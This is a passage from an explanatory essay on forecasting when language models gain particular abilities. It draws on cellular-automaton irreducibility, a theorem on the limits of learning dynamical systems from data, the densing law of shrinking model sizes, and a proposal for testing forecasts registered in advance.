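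The result was less impressive for rule 110, the only one of the 256 rules they knew to be irreducible. Its simplest block description tracks a pattern that never appears after the start, so the prediction is correct but trivial. They could not simplify 16 of the rules at all and did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

Physics relies on the same kind of simplification. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10^25 air molecules, whose paths become unpredictable after a few collisions. Physicists can predict the air pressure without knowing those paths. If the molecules move independently, the number in one half of the room typically varies by only about three parts in ten trillion. Physicists can also predict some thresholds this way, such as how far the boiling point of water falls at high altitude.

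However, we can answer only some questions with a simplified description. With the one for rule 146, we can predict what happens to solid runs of cells, but not whether a particular cell will be on. Loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so it behaves rather like pressure. The ability to add ten-digit numbers might also depend on a few measurable quantities, or it might depend on details that any manageable description would leave out, and we can't tell which from irreducibility alone.

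### Systems that no algorithm can learn

*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) proves a limit on learning from data. The paper studies systems that change step by step according to an unknown rule. The learner sees pairs of states, each showing the system before and after a step, and has to work out the system's spectrum, which describes how its underlying patterns oscillate, grow or fade.

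One proof shows that, for two broad classes of systems, no sequence of algorithms converges to the right spectrum for every system in the class, even with unlimited data and ever larger models. Randomised methods can't guarantee better than a 50% chance of success. The proof constructs adversarial systems that fit the data a method has seen but otherwise behave in a way that makes its answer wrong. In one class, the method can't determine when it has enough data, and in the other, it can't reliably separate temporary from lasting behaviour.

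The theorem is narrower than The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists reveal limits of AI* suggests, which presented it as proof that AI cannot solve some problems at all. Colbrook and colleagues also give an algorithm that converges, with error bounds, if the learner knows how smooth the system is and the system preserves volume as it evolves, as an idealised frictionless one does. Without that knowledge, a learner can still approach the answer through two or three successive limits, for example by first letting the amount of data grow without end and then the number of quantities measured. But there is no general rule for deciding when the learner has enough data to move to the next stage.

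They also applied their methods to satellite records of Arctic sea ice. For forecasts more than a month ahead, they predicted which areas would be open water more accurately than IceNet, a leading deep-learning system. Their model trained on a laptop in under a second, while IceNet took over a day on a graphics processor. So researchers can make good forecasts for a particular system even if the problem is unsolvable for systems of that kind in general.

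None of this is about thresholds in language models, and developers know the rule by which training changes the weights, whereas the learner in the theorem does not. But a forecaster whose small models all score zero is in a similar position to that learner and needs an assumption about how ability grows. A causal theory would provide that assumption. The theory could be wrong about contrived tasks and still work for ordinary ones, if ordinary tasks have enough in common.

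### A size that keeps shrinking

If a theory correctly predicted that models would pass a certain exam at 70 billion parameters, that figure could soon be out of date, because developers keep getting the same results from smaller models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures how quickly this happens.

Sun Maosong's team at Tsinghua University defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number it has. A model with 2 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Among 29 open models tested on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The later published version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's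 team proposes "Densing Law"* (Tsinghua University).

At that rate, the model size needed for a fixed score falls nearly 11-fold a year. The exam score that required 70 billion parameters would require 6.5 billion a year later and about 600 million after two years. After five years it would require about 480,000, which at 2 bits each could hold less than a million bits of knowledge. The trend can't last that long for an exam that requires many facts.

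The exact rate is uncertain because it depends on the benchmarks and the reference models. Xiao and colleagues also develop MiniCPM, a family of small models that is a prominent example of rising density, and they trained the reference models on text from MiniCPM. Newer models may also have trained on more text that resembles well-known benchmarks. Most of the small reference models did no better than guessing, a common problem in forecasting, so the team had to use other developers' models to connect loss to scores.

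In 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested whether obscure facts follow the same trend, using questions such as when an institution was founded. If they did, accuracy at a given model size should rise by about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 open models, it rose by about 1.6 points a year, and the margin of error included zero. The paper, a single-author preprint from the company Pine AI, presents this as falsifying the densing law. But Xiao and colleagues had used different benchmarks, so the result more directly shows that their law does not extend to obscure facts.

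Size therefore seems to be a much more stable predictor of factual knowledge than of reasoning. Even for knowledge, a forecaster has to specify which parameters to count. Among networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual scores, while the number used per token explained 41%.

A forecaster can account for the falling sizes by stating the training recipe along with the threshold. "This recipe needs 70 billion parameters" stays true after someone finds a better recipe. But such a forecast does not anticipate new methods. If the densing trend continued for two years, the figure would be over 100 times too high for the best recipe then available. A causal theory might predict the effect of a new method, but only from a description so detailed that whoever wrote it would already have invented the method.

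### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

Many researchers take the middle position that overall performance is predictable but particular abilities are not. Ganguli and colleagues compare abilities to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a season's average.

Amodei told Patel in 2023 that developers could sometimes predict loss to several significant figures, but that it was very hard to predict when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. In 2026, he told Patel that the technology had advanced as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

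*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* adds that Patel judged one of Amodei's broad 2023 forecasts basically accurate. Amodei had expected models that would be hard to tell from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. One person's recollections and a single forecast are weak evidence, but they fit the pattern.

The average threshold across many tasks is easier to predict than the threshold for a single task because errors in the individual estimates partly cancel. If a forecaster's estimates of 100 thresholds are each typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, the average of the estimates on a logarithmic scale will typically be wrong by a factor of only about 1.26. Averaging helps less when several tasks depend on the same skill, because their errors will tend to go in the same direction.

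The comparison with weather may make particular abilities seem less predictable than they are. A day's weather happens only once, but developers can train many small models with the same recipe and see which results repeat. Liu and colleagues found that the models they studied learned tasks in broadly the same order, which would be surprising if each ability were as unpredictable as the weather. Amodei himself described the probability of a correct sum rising from one in a million to one in a thousand long before a model got the answer right. The middle position therefore describes current forecasting well, but no one has shown that the limits it describes are permanent.

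Researchers could test such a theory by registering forecasts in advance. They might choose 50 defined tasks that all their small models fail, then use the task descriptions, the training text and the training recipe to predict the model size at which each task will be learned, to within a factor of three and with 90% confidence. If that confidence is justified, about 45 of the 50 ranges should contain the true size. The forecasts should also be more accurate than predicting the same typical size for every task. To test whether the theory identifies causes, the researchers could include ten times as many examples of some tasks in the training text and predict how far those sizes would change. Checking the forecasts would require a series of large models, which few organisations could afford.

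Success would be strong evidence against the view that only averages are predictable. Failure would be harder to interpret, because if the forecasters had guessed how often the text used each skill, wrong guesses might explain it. Repeated failure after accurate measurements would be stronger evidence that only averages are predictable, especially if large models that differed only in their random seeds learned very different sets of tasks. In that case, even a perfect theory based on size and recipe could give only probabilities for many abilities.
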